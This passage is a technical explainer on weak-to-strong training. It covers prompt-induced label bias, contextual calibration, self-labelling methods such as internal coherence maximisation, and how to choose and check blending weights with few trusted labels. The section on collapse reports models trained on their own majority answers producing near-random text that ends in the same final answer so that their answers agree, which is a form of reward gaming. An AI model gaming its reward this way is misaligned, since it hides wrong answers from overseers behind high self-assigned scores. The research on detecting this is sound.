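GPT-3 tended to give answers that appeared often in the prompt's examples. In a test of factual recall with four examples per prompt, half of its answers matched an answer in the examples, although only a quarter of the correct answers did.

It also favoured the label of the last example. After three positive reviews and one negative, it called nearly 90% of new reviews negative.

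On a set of texts divided equally among 14 topics, GPT-3 also tended to predict a topic more often if the topic's name was more common on the web. It predicted "book" 11 times as often as "artist".

When the options are labelled with letters, a model may be biased toward one letter. If it gives A a probability of 0.60 when both responses are identical, that bias will favor whichever response is labelled A.

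GPT-3 is long obsolete, so these figures illustrate the kinds of bias but not their size in current models. Liu's 2026 tests with identically labelled examples showed that the bias towards frequent labels has not disappeared. Formatting also still matters. In a LessWrong post, Shrivastava, Qi and colleagues report that a stray space at the end of a prompt made Llama models predict a number instead of a word. Removing the space improved zero-shot accuracy slightly and few-shot accuracy by more.

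### How the bias gets into the target

Zhao and colleagues found that the biases they studied usually shift all of a model's predictions in the same direction. With one prompt, GPT-3 gave too many reviews a high probability of being positive. Moving the cut-off from 0.50 to 0.68 would have made it 94% accurate, so the model ranked the reviews well and its only problem was that the cut-off was too low.

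A shift like this can make a blend worse than the weak labels alone. Suppose the true answer to a group of similar questions is "no", and the supervisor gives hard labels that are right 70% of the time. The average weak label is 0.30, so a student that can't tell the questions apart answers "no" to all of them. The prompted prediction would be 0.40 on each question without bias, but the prompt's bias towards "yes" raises it to 0.73. At α = 0.5, the average target is 0.51, and the student answers "yes" to the whole group. More data wouldn't help, because the bias raises the prediction on every question.

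Contextual calibration, the remedy that Zhao and colleagues propose, measures the bias by replacing the question with an empty one, such as "N/A". If *b* is the probability of "yes" for the empty question and *p* the prediction for a real one, the corrected prediction is

$$p_{\text{cal}} = \frac{p/b}{p/b + (1-p)/(1-b)}$$

Suppose the model gives "yes" a probability of 0.80 on the empty question and 0.70 on the real one. Dividing the real probabilities by the empty ones gives 0.70/0.80 = 0.875 for "yes" and 0.30/0.20 = 1.5 for "no". Rescaling these to sum to 1 gives "yes" a probability of 0.37, so the answer changes to "no". In log-odds, this correction subtracts the empty question's value from every prediction. With the same baseline, it brings the 0.73 in the earlier example back to 0.40, the average target falls to 0.35, and the student answers "no" again.

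The gains were largest where the bias was strong. On news topics, with no examples in the prompt, the largest GPT-3's accuracy rose from 43.9% to 73.9%. On film reviews with eight examples, the small version improved from 54.0% to 82.0%, while the largest fell from 95.6% to 95.3%. The choice of empty question also matters. In one test on film reviews, accuracy was 66.5% without correction, 69.1% with "the" as the empty question, and 79.0% with an average over three different ones.

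*Yuan 1.0* (2021) applies a similar correction to a 245-billion-parameter Chinese language model and uses five synonyms for each label, so the result depends less on how common any one word is.

Contextual calibration adjusts the model's predictions so that an empty question gets even odds, which is reasonable only if the answers are about equally common. Suppose 10% of a set of scripts are malicious, and the model sensibly gives an empty script a 0.10 probability of being malicious. The correction would raise a script's probability from 0.30 to 0.79. The method also assumes that the bias is the same for every question, so it can't correct a bias that depends on what the question says. Despite its name, it doesn't ensure that predictions of 0.70 are right 70% of the time.

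### Averaging, swapping and balancing

Averaging over several templates, as EM Posterior does, reduces bias only if the templates' biases differ. If three templates shift the log-odds of "yes" by 1.0, 0.2 and −0.6, the average shift is only 0.2. But if all three shift them by 0.8 because "yes" is the more common word, the average shift is still 0.8.

Averaging a model's predictions over both orders of two responses can cancel its preference for a letter or position. Suppose a model favours the better response by 0.5 in log-odds and the letter A by 1.2. The log-odds of choosing the better response are 1.7 when it is labelled A (a probability of 0.85) and −0.7 when it is labelled B (a probability of 0.33). Averaging the log-odds gives 0.5, a probability of 0.62, and cancels the preference for A exactly if that preference is equally strong in both orders. Averaging the probabilities gives 0.59,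 so the preference cancels only approximately.

Swapping can't remove a preference for something in the response itself, such as its length, because that moves with the response. Canavan and colleagues tested features of this kind on pairs of maths solutions, one right and one wrong. They picked one of the two at random and added punctuation to it, changed its tense, or had a character in the prompt agree with it. Methods that get answers from a model without labels did worse when the added feature was salient. Most methods classified political statements by their leaning even when prompted for factual correctness.

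The corrections above would probably all miss this. An empty question has no political leaning, and different templates contain the same statement. The overall share of "yes" answers can also look normal if the misleading feature is equally common among right and wrong answers.

Class balancing sets the threshold so that a chosen share of predictions is "yes". This removes any uniform shift in the model's scores, whatever its source, but leaves the ranking unchanged. Burns and colleagues set the threshold so that half of each batch is labelled "yes". On a batch of 100 scripts of which 10 are malicious, this would label 50 as malicious, so at least 40 of those labels would be wrong however well the model ranked the scripts.

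Taking the share of malicious scripts from the weak labels instead helps only partly. If 10 of 100 scripts are malicious, a supervisor that is right 80% of the time on both kinds would label 26 malicious, 8 correctly and 18 wrongly. Canavan and colleagues trained malicious-script detectors on sets that were 50%, 99% or 100% safe. None of the methods they studied, with or without labels from easier tasks, was reliable on unbalanced data.

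### Why the bias outlasts the prompt

Before fine-tuning, the bias comes from a particular prompt, and a better prompt can avoid it. Fine-tuning on biased targets trains the bias into the student's weights, and changing the prompt may no longer help. A uniform bias is also very easy to learn, because a classifier can fit it by changing a single constant in its output layer, whereas answering correctly requires distinguishing between the questions.

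Further rounds of training can strengthen the bias if they treat the student's new confidence as evidence, because that confidence can grow without any new information about the question. Suppose the true answer is "no", but a biased student answers "yes" 60% of the time. If it answers five times, the majority is "yes" in 68% of cases. If each round of training raises the student's own rate to match the majority's, the majority is "yes" 81% of the time in the next round and 95% in the round after that.

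*Consistent Paths Lead to Truth* (2025) proves a general version of this. Training that rewards a model for matching its own majority answer drives the probability of its most likely answer to 1, whether or not that answer is right.

Image classification researchers call this confirmation bias. In *Pseudo-Labeling and Confirmation Bias in Deep Semi-Supervised Learning*, Arazo, Ortego and colleagues (2019) define it as overfitting to a network's own incorrect labels. They gave a network 500 labelled photographs from CIFAR-10, and it labelled the rest, updating those labels after every pass through the data. The network's wrong predictions became much more confident, and its error rate was 52.4%, compared with 11.4% when it was given 4,000 true labels.

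With 500 labels, the error fell to 35.1% when at least 16 of the 100 images in each batch had true labels. It fell to 32.1% with mixup, which trains the network on weighted averages of two images and their labels, and to 13.7% with both changes. Training regularly on labels that the network hadn't produced therefore helped, though these labels were correct and a weak supervisor's often aren't.

*Active Self-Semi-Supervised Learning for Few Labeled Samples* (2022) also found that confirmation bias is worse with fewer true labels, and that extra labels help more when they come early in training. A network's own labels contain the most mistakes early on. This suggests that accurate prompted predictions would help most at the start of training, when biased ones would also probably do the most harm.

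Arazo and colleagues also show how much confidence training can depend on class balancing. Their loss has one term that rewards confident predictions and another that penalises predicting some classes more often than others. On CIFAR-10, with a weight of 2 on confidence and 0.1 on balance, the error was 84%, close to the 90% expected from guessing among ten classes. Raising the weight on balance to 2 cut the error to 23%. CIFAR-10 has equal numbers of each class, so the balancing term pushed predictions towards the true proportions. The experiments don't show what happens when classes are unequal, which Arazo and colleagues leave to future work.

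### Training without any weak labels

At a mixing weight of 1, the weak labels disappear and the student trains only on its own answers. *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* does this with a search called internal coherence maximisation (ICM). It gives a complete set of labels *y* for the questions *x* the score

$$c\sum_i \log P(y_i \mid x_i,\ \text{all other labelled examples}) \;-\; \text{number of contradictions}$$

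where *c* is usually between 20 and 50. The first part is high when the model can predict each label from all the others. A contradiction might be two different answers to the same maths problem that are both labelled correct, or a claim that response A is better than B alongside a claim that B is better than A.

The search works like this:

1. Choose a few examples, typically eight, and label them at random.
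2. Pick another example and give it the label that the model predicts from the labelled ones.
3. Resolve any contradictions by choosing the consistent labels with the highest score.
4. Keep the change if the score rises. If it falls, keep the change only occasionally, and less often as the search goes on.
5. Repeat, sometimes returning to examples that already have labels.

When the search started from zero-shot predictions for every example, it often got stuck in a poor solution, so even a method built to revise its labels had trouble correcting the errors from the first prompt. Starting from a few deliberately wrong labels did much less damage because the search could correct them.

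The table gives the accuracy, in percent, of Llama models fine-tuned on different labels. The zero-shot figures are for the same models before fine-tuning.

| Task | Zero-shot | Labels from GPT-4o | ICM labels | Reference labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Checking maths solutions | 48 | 75.1 | 77.0 | 78.1 (true) |
| TruthfulQA | 60 | 81.9 | 90.9 | 92.0 (true) |
| Comparing assistant responses | 50 | 65.2 | 68.0 | 65.5 (crowdworkers) |

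The rule against contradictions mattered most when comparing responses. Without it, the search almost always gave every example the same label, since a label is easy to predict when all the others are identical. The search thus reinforced the bias towards frequent answers. Each pair of responses appears in both orders, so the rule works much like order swapping and also forces half of the labels to be "yes".

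ICM failed on a task whose goal the model couldn't have guessed. The researchers generated pairs of poems in which only one mentioned the sun, always counted that one as better, and asked the model only which poem was better. Accuracy was no better than chance. Labels can be perfectly consistent with one another and still be based on a different criterion from the intended one.

Human labels also did better in some realistic tests. With Claude 4 Sonnet and 5,000 comparisons, a reward model trained on production-quality human labels was more accurate on average than one trained with ICM. On two difficult test sets, most reward models scored close to chance, while the one trained on human labels reached 66% accuracy. With the weaker Claude 3.5 Haiku, the reward model trained with ICM was more accurate, as Anthropic also reports in its post on the method.

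Shrivastava and colleagues repeated the main tasks with much simpler methods. Few-shot prompts with random labels closed 53% to 93% of the accuracy gap between zero-shot prompts and prompts with many true labels. They then used the model's predictions as the examples in the next prompt and removed contradictions, which closed 83% to 100% of the gap. Much of ICM's gain may therefore come from showing the model what the task looks like and enforcing consistency, rather than from the search.

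They also found that the TruthfulQA experiment leaked label information, because its consistency rule used the true labels to decide which answers had to share a label. If a question had several false answers and the model labelled one of them correctly, the rule could correct the others too, so the 90.9% is probably too high. When they ran the published code on the response comparisons, label accuracy rose to about 75% and then fell to about 46% before the search had labelled all 256 examples. The original authors confirmed that the settings were the same.

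*Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* (2026) offers a theory of when such methods should work. It defines coherence as the joint likelihood of a model's answers and proves that optimising it succeeds when the pretrained model approximates the process that generated the data well. The sun poems plainly violate this condition. A popular misconception would too if the model assigned it a higher probability than the truth, because the most coherent labels could then be consistently wrong.

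### Improvement followed by collapse

Training on self-generated labels can improve a model for a long time before it fails. In *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025) had Qwen2.5-Math-7B answer each maths problem 32 times and rewarded the answers that matched the most common one. On two of three training sets, the model's best test accuracy was about the same as with rewards based on true answers.

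On the third and hardest set, test accuracy rose for about 400 to 600 steps and then fell sharply. It peaked at about three quarters of the accuracy that training on true answers eventually reached. The model's self-assigned reward jumped just as its accuracy collapsed. By then it was producing nearly random text followed by the same final answer to almost every problem, which guarantees that its answers agree.

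*Co-rewarding* (2025) found that training could collapse when a model generated its own reward, whether for matching the majority answer, for certainty or for low entropy. After collapsing on maths, models trained for certainty or low entropy also got worse at coding and general knowledge, while those trained by majority voting largely kept these abilities. The majority-voting models seemed to have learned only to put the same wrong answer in the box for the final result.

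Training can also reinforce a preference for a single answer letter. In an experiment in *When Does Exploration Prevent Collapse?* (2026), Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct answered 64 ten-option questions with one letter each and trained on agreement among its own answers. It ended up giving the same letter for most of the questions. The questions shared trainable weights, so a growing preference for a letter on some of them could spread to the rest.

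A bonus for exploration could prevent this collapse, but reversing it took a stronger bonus. In one version of the training, a model that started with varied answers stayed varied with a bonus only 50% to 88% as strong as the one predicted to reverse a collapse. The experiment used a small model and few runs, but it suggests that correcting a prompt's bias before training is easier than undoing its effect afterwards.

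Shafayat and colleagues found that freezing the labels made training much more stable. They collected majority answers once, from the original model, and trained on those. Accuracy was comparable to training with changing labels. Using only the easiest third of the problems also delayed the collapse considerably.

Shrivastava and colleagues report less encouraging results. When they increased the training set from about 2,000 examples to about 30,000, true labels improved accuracy by about 10 points, but most of the self-labelling methods gained nothing, and some collapsed to between 50% and 55% accuracy within two passes through the data. Fixing the labels prevented the collapse, but the extra examples still didn't improve accuracy. On small training sets, fixed labels could also do significantly worse than labels that the model updated as it learned. Fixed labels keep whatever bias the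 model's initial predictions had, but that bias can't grow from round to round.

### What a weak label adds

The student can learn from weak labels which task is intended. If a supervisor preferred the poem about the sun in only 70% of pairs, its labels would still show that the task is to choose that poem. The student could not learn this from agreement among its own predictions, however strong.

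Weak labels also discourage the student from giving the same answer to every question. Suppose half of the true answers are "yes" and half are "no", and the supervisor is right 70% of the time on each half. A student that always answers "yes" agrees with 50% of the weak labels, while one that is always right agrees with 70%. Self-agreement doesn't separate these two students, because both can be perfectly consistent. Training on the weak labels favours the correct student over the one that always answers "yes", although it favours an exact copy of the supervisor even more, because the copy agrees with every weak label.

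This protection disappears if the supervisor shares the prompt's bias. Suppose the supervisor labels every true "yes" correctly but also answers "yes" to 60% of the true "no" questions. It is still right 70% of the time, but 80% of its labels are now "yes". A student that always answers "yes" would therefore agree with more of the labels (80%) than a student that is always right (70%). Blending these labels with predictions from a prompt that also favours "yes" would reinforce the bias.

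## How can the weight be chosen and the result checked without true labels?

With true labels, a developer can choose α by training a student at each of several weights and keeping the one that answers the most held-out questions correctly. Without them, the developer can measure how often each student agrees with held-out weak labels and how confident it is. Selecting for agreement favours a low α, because agreement is highest for a student that copies the supervisor. Confidence tends to be highest for a student that has reinforced its own early answers, so selecting for it favours a high α.

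Suppose the supervisor is right on 70% of yes-or-no questions, and two students have these scores:

| Student | Agreement with weak labels | Average confidence | Possible accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, low α | 90% | 0.80 | 60% to 80% |
| B, high α | 70% | 0.95 | 40% to 100% |

Choosing by agreement gives A, and choosing by confidence gives B. The last column shows every accuracy compatible with the agreement score. Out of 1,000 questions, B might match 640 of the supervisor's 700 right answers and 60 of its 300 wrong ones, which makes B 88% accurate. If it matches 500 and 200 instead, it has the same agreement score but is only 60% accurate, and it could be highly confident in either case.

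Scoring each student against its own blended target doesn't work either, because the target changes with α. When α = 1 and the target is the student's own current prediction hardened into a single label, a student that is certain of all its answers has a loss close to zero, whether or not the answers are right.

### Choosing when to stop

Burns and colleagues faced a similar choice in deciding when to stop training. On the language tasks, they used accuracy against held-out weak labels. They then measured how much better they could have done by stopping at the best point according to true labels.

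Across all pairs of models, stopping training early by true labels gave a median PGR about 15 points higher than training to the end, and about 10 points higher than stopping by weak labels. Stopping by weak labels therefore gave about a third of the gain from stopping by true labels. Weak labels can show that a student is learning the task, but not when it starts to learn the supervisor's mistakes, because the supervisor makes the same kinds of mistakes on held-out questions.

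On reward modelling, using true labels to decide when to stop training typically added about 5 points compared with training to the end. All these gains may be slightly overestimated, because the best of many noisy test scores is partly due to luck.

For the widest gaps, the confidence loss cut the advantage of true labels over weak ones from about 15 points to about 5, so the stopping point matters less. But it adds another setting to choose, α. Burns and colleagues borrowed α from smaller models and other datasets, which is reasonable but can fail. When Wen and colleagues transferred methods from chat to code, one of them failed.

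### What 100 trusted labels can show

A small trusted sample, in which an expert has carefully checked each answer, is most useful on questions where the student and supervisor disagree. If they disagree on a yes-or-no question, exactly one of them is right. Questions where they agree don't affect the difference in their accuracy, because they are both right or both wrong.

Suppose the expert checks 100 randomly chosen disagreements and the student is right in 60 of them. The standard error is

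$$\sqrt{\frac{0.6 \times 0.4}{100}} \approx 0.049$$

The 95% interval is about two standard errors either way, or roughly 50% to 70%. The student is probably better than its supervisor, but the evidence only just meets the usual standard. If the two disagree on 20% of all questions, the student's accuracy is higher by 0.20 × (0.60 − 0.40), or 4 points, with an interval from about 0 to 8. Checking 400 disagreements would halve the interval's width. If the expert instead checked 100 questions chosen from the whole dataset, only about 20 would be disagreements, and the interval for the student's share of wins would be about 39% to 81%.

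The same kind of check can also give a value for α before training. If the prompted answer wins 60 of 100 disagreements with the weak label, the earlier formula for hard answers gives 0.60 as the best weight for the targets, with a range of about 0.50 to 0.70.

Comparing many students on the same sample makes the best one look better than it is. Suppose ten students each have a 50% chance of being right when they disagree with the supervisor, and their results are independent. If each is scored on 100 disagreements, the best will appear to be right in about 58 of them on average. The final check therefore needs trusted labels that were not used to choose the student.

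Trusted labels can also be used for training. Burns and colleagues fine-tuned models on weak labels, then used true labels to fit a linear classifier to the models' final activations. This classifier averaged 78% accuracy on some of the language tasks, compared with 72% for the same kind of classifier fitted to the original models. Fully fine-tuning the original models on true labels gave 82%. The gain from 72% to 78% shows that training on weak labels, despite their errors, had made the right answers easier to recover from the models' activations.

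### Dividing a budget between good and weak labels

In *Balancing Label Quantity and Quality for Scalable Elicitation*, Mallen and Belrose (2024) studied how to divide a fixed budget between good labels and weak ones. They set notional prices of $1 for a good label and usually $0.10 for a weak one. They trained Llama 3 8B first on weak labels from Qwen1.5 0.5B, then on good labels for different examples. Labels used to decide when to stop training also counted towards the budget.

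The table gives the best average accuracy on three tasks, and the share of labels that were weak in the best split.

| Budget | Weak share of labels | Two-stage training | With two weakly labelled examples in the prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| $17 | 100% | 60% | 63% |
| $65 | 100% | 70% | 75% |
| $257 | 90% | 77% | 77% |
| $1,025 | 30% | 82% | 84% |
| $4,097 | 0% | 87% | 88% |

With very little money, buying weak labels worked better because the budget would have bought too few good ones to train on. With a large budget, buying only good labels worked best, and in between, a mixture did. In the best mixture at $257, nine labels in ten were weak, so at these prices roughly half of the money went to good labels. Mallen and Belrose found the best splits by comparing test results, so a developer without true labels wouldn't know the right split in advance.

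Adding two examples to every prompt raised accuracy by up to 5 points. It mattered little whether the examples had good or weak labels, but the quality of the fine-tuning labels mattered much more. The confidence loss gave no improvement at any budget in the table, which is consistent with EleutherAI's earlier results on models of this size.

Another strategy was to buy good labels for the examples the student was least certain about after the weak stage. This raised accuracy from 77% to 79% at a budget of $257 and made no difference at the other budgets. It also requires experts to label examples between the two stages of training. *Optimal Budgeted Adaptation of Large Language Models* (Wang, Shen and colleagues, 2026) proves a guarantee, under simplifying linear assumptions, for a related scheme that uses a confidence test to select which labels to buy.

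Larger models may need very few good labels. On questions from MMLU, 256 good labels were enough to elicit most of Llama 3 70B's capability, but not reliably enough for the 8B model. GPT-4o-mini reached 92% with ten labels, the minimum that OpenAI's fine-tuning service accepted, though it had already been trained further after pretraining, which may have made the task unusually easy. Still, a developer who can get a trusted sample should check whether training on it directly works better than blending.

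### When labels from a prompted model stop helping

Xu, James and Ryu (2026) made this comparison on medical images in *From Theory to Decision Rule*. They prompted BiomedCLIP, a model that matches medical images with text, to label images, then trained smaller networks on those labels together with experts' labels. The students were different networks from the prompted model, and the experts' labels replaced a weak supervisor's.

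On images of lymph-node tissue, the student's ROC AUC with 10 expert labels was 0.58. Adding 50,000 prompted labels raised it to 0.85. With 100 expert labels, the student scored 0.87 without the prompted labels and 0.85 with them. With 5,000, it scored 0.97 without them and 0.87 with them. Prompted labels started to reduce performance between 20 and 50 expert labels for skin lesions, and between 250 and 500 for chest X-rays.

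Xu and colleagues turn this into a rule that needs only a small set of expert labels for validation. The developer trains one student on expert labels alone, then estimates the best score a student could reach with prompted labels, for example by training another student almost entirely on them. The developer adds the prompted labels to training only if the second score is higher.

The rule predicted the direction of the effect in 39 of 42 settings, including all 30 where the effect was clearly different from zero. In a few settings it could not have been wrong, because the estimated ceiling was the score of the student whose gain it was predicting. The rule was least reliable where a developer would need it most. With 10 or 20 expert labels for skin lesions, one run in three could lead to the opposite decision. A cautious version, which added prompted labels only when the two confidence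 intervals didn't overlap, made no wrong recommendations but recommended adding them in only 11 of the 42 settings.

An average score can also hide harm to one group. With 50 expert labels, prompted labels raised the average AUC on chest X-rays by up to 0.09, but they made the student worse at recognising X-rays with no abnormality. The prompt asked whether an image was abnormal, and the researchers used the same score for all 15 labels, including "No Finding", even though a high score is evidence against that label. A trusted sample should therefore be large enough to check important groups separately.

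Flipping true labels at random to simulate a weak source is a poor substitute for checking the real one. On the tissue images, BiomedCLIP was wrong 27% of the time, and the student trained on its labels reached an AUC of about 0.85, compared with about 0.95 when the same share of errors was random. On chest X-rays, random errors did more harm than BiomedCLIP's, because most findings are rare and random flips created far more false positives than there were true positives. An α tuned on simulated errors could therefore be much too high or much too low.

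The wording of the prompt also mattered. Across four prompts for skin lesions, BiomedCLIP's AUC ranged from 0.54 to 0.67. With 100 expert labels, the reported effect of adding BiomedCLIP's labels ranged from a loss of 0.05 to a gain of 0.12. The rule would have added them for all four prompts, including the one that lowered AUC. The gains are also doubtful, because the figures imply an AUC of 0.53 for expert labels alone, whereas the main results give 0.66 for the same number of labels. Compared with 0.66, even the best prompt would have brought no gain.

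### Comparisons that a claim of success needs

A blended student that beats its supervisor may do so for reasons unrelated to blending. Five comparisons separate the main possibilities.

| Compare the blend with | Explanation it can rule out |
|---|---|
| The prompted model alone, after calibration | Correcting the prompt's bias would have been enough |
| Training on weak labels alone | Ordinary weak-to-strong training already gives the gain |
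| The same blend with prompted predictions shuffled across examples | The gain comes from softer targets or a different balance of answers |
| The same blend with several other prompts | The gain depends on one lucky wording |
| All of these on a dataset that played no part in tuning | The method or its α suits only the data on which the researchers chose it |

The prompted model has to be calibrated before anything is compared with it. Suppose the supervisor is 70% accurate, the prompted model 62% before calibration and the blended student 78%. The student beats both, but if a simple correction brings the prompted model to 80%, the weak labels and fine-tuning have produced a worse model than calibration alone.

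The baseline trained on weak labels alone should use the same examples and the same amount of tuning as the blend. Otherwise, the blend may score higher only because the researchers tried more settings for it.

Shuffling the prompted predictions gives each example a prediction made for a different one. The predictions keep their average and spread but lose their connection to the questions. If the weak labels are hard (0 or 1), the prompted predictions average 0.50 and α is 0.3, the average target after shuffling is 0.15 for a weak "no" and 0.85 for a weak "yes". Softer targets alone can reduce overfitting to wrong labels. If the shuffled blend does as well as the real one, the strong model's knowledge of particular questions did not help.

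A stricter version shuffles the prompted answers only among examples with the same weak label. This also preserves how often they agree with each weak label, so it tests whether the gain comes only from adjusting the supervisor's overall confidence in "yes" and "no". For the confidence loss, the equivalent test shuffles the student's hardened predictions within each batch.

Researchers who test several prompts should fix the list before seeing any scores, and should report the spread of results as well as the average. Using true labels to pick the best prompt relies on information that a developer wouldn't have.

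Scoring any of these comparisons requires some true labels. Researchers can run the comparisons on related tasks where such labels exist, then use a small set of trusted labels to check examples where the blended student and the strongest alternative disagree. If a poor result on a dataset leads them to change α or the prompt, that dataset has become part of the tuning data, and they need another for the final test.
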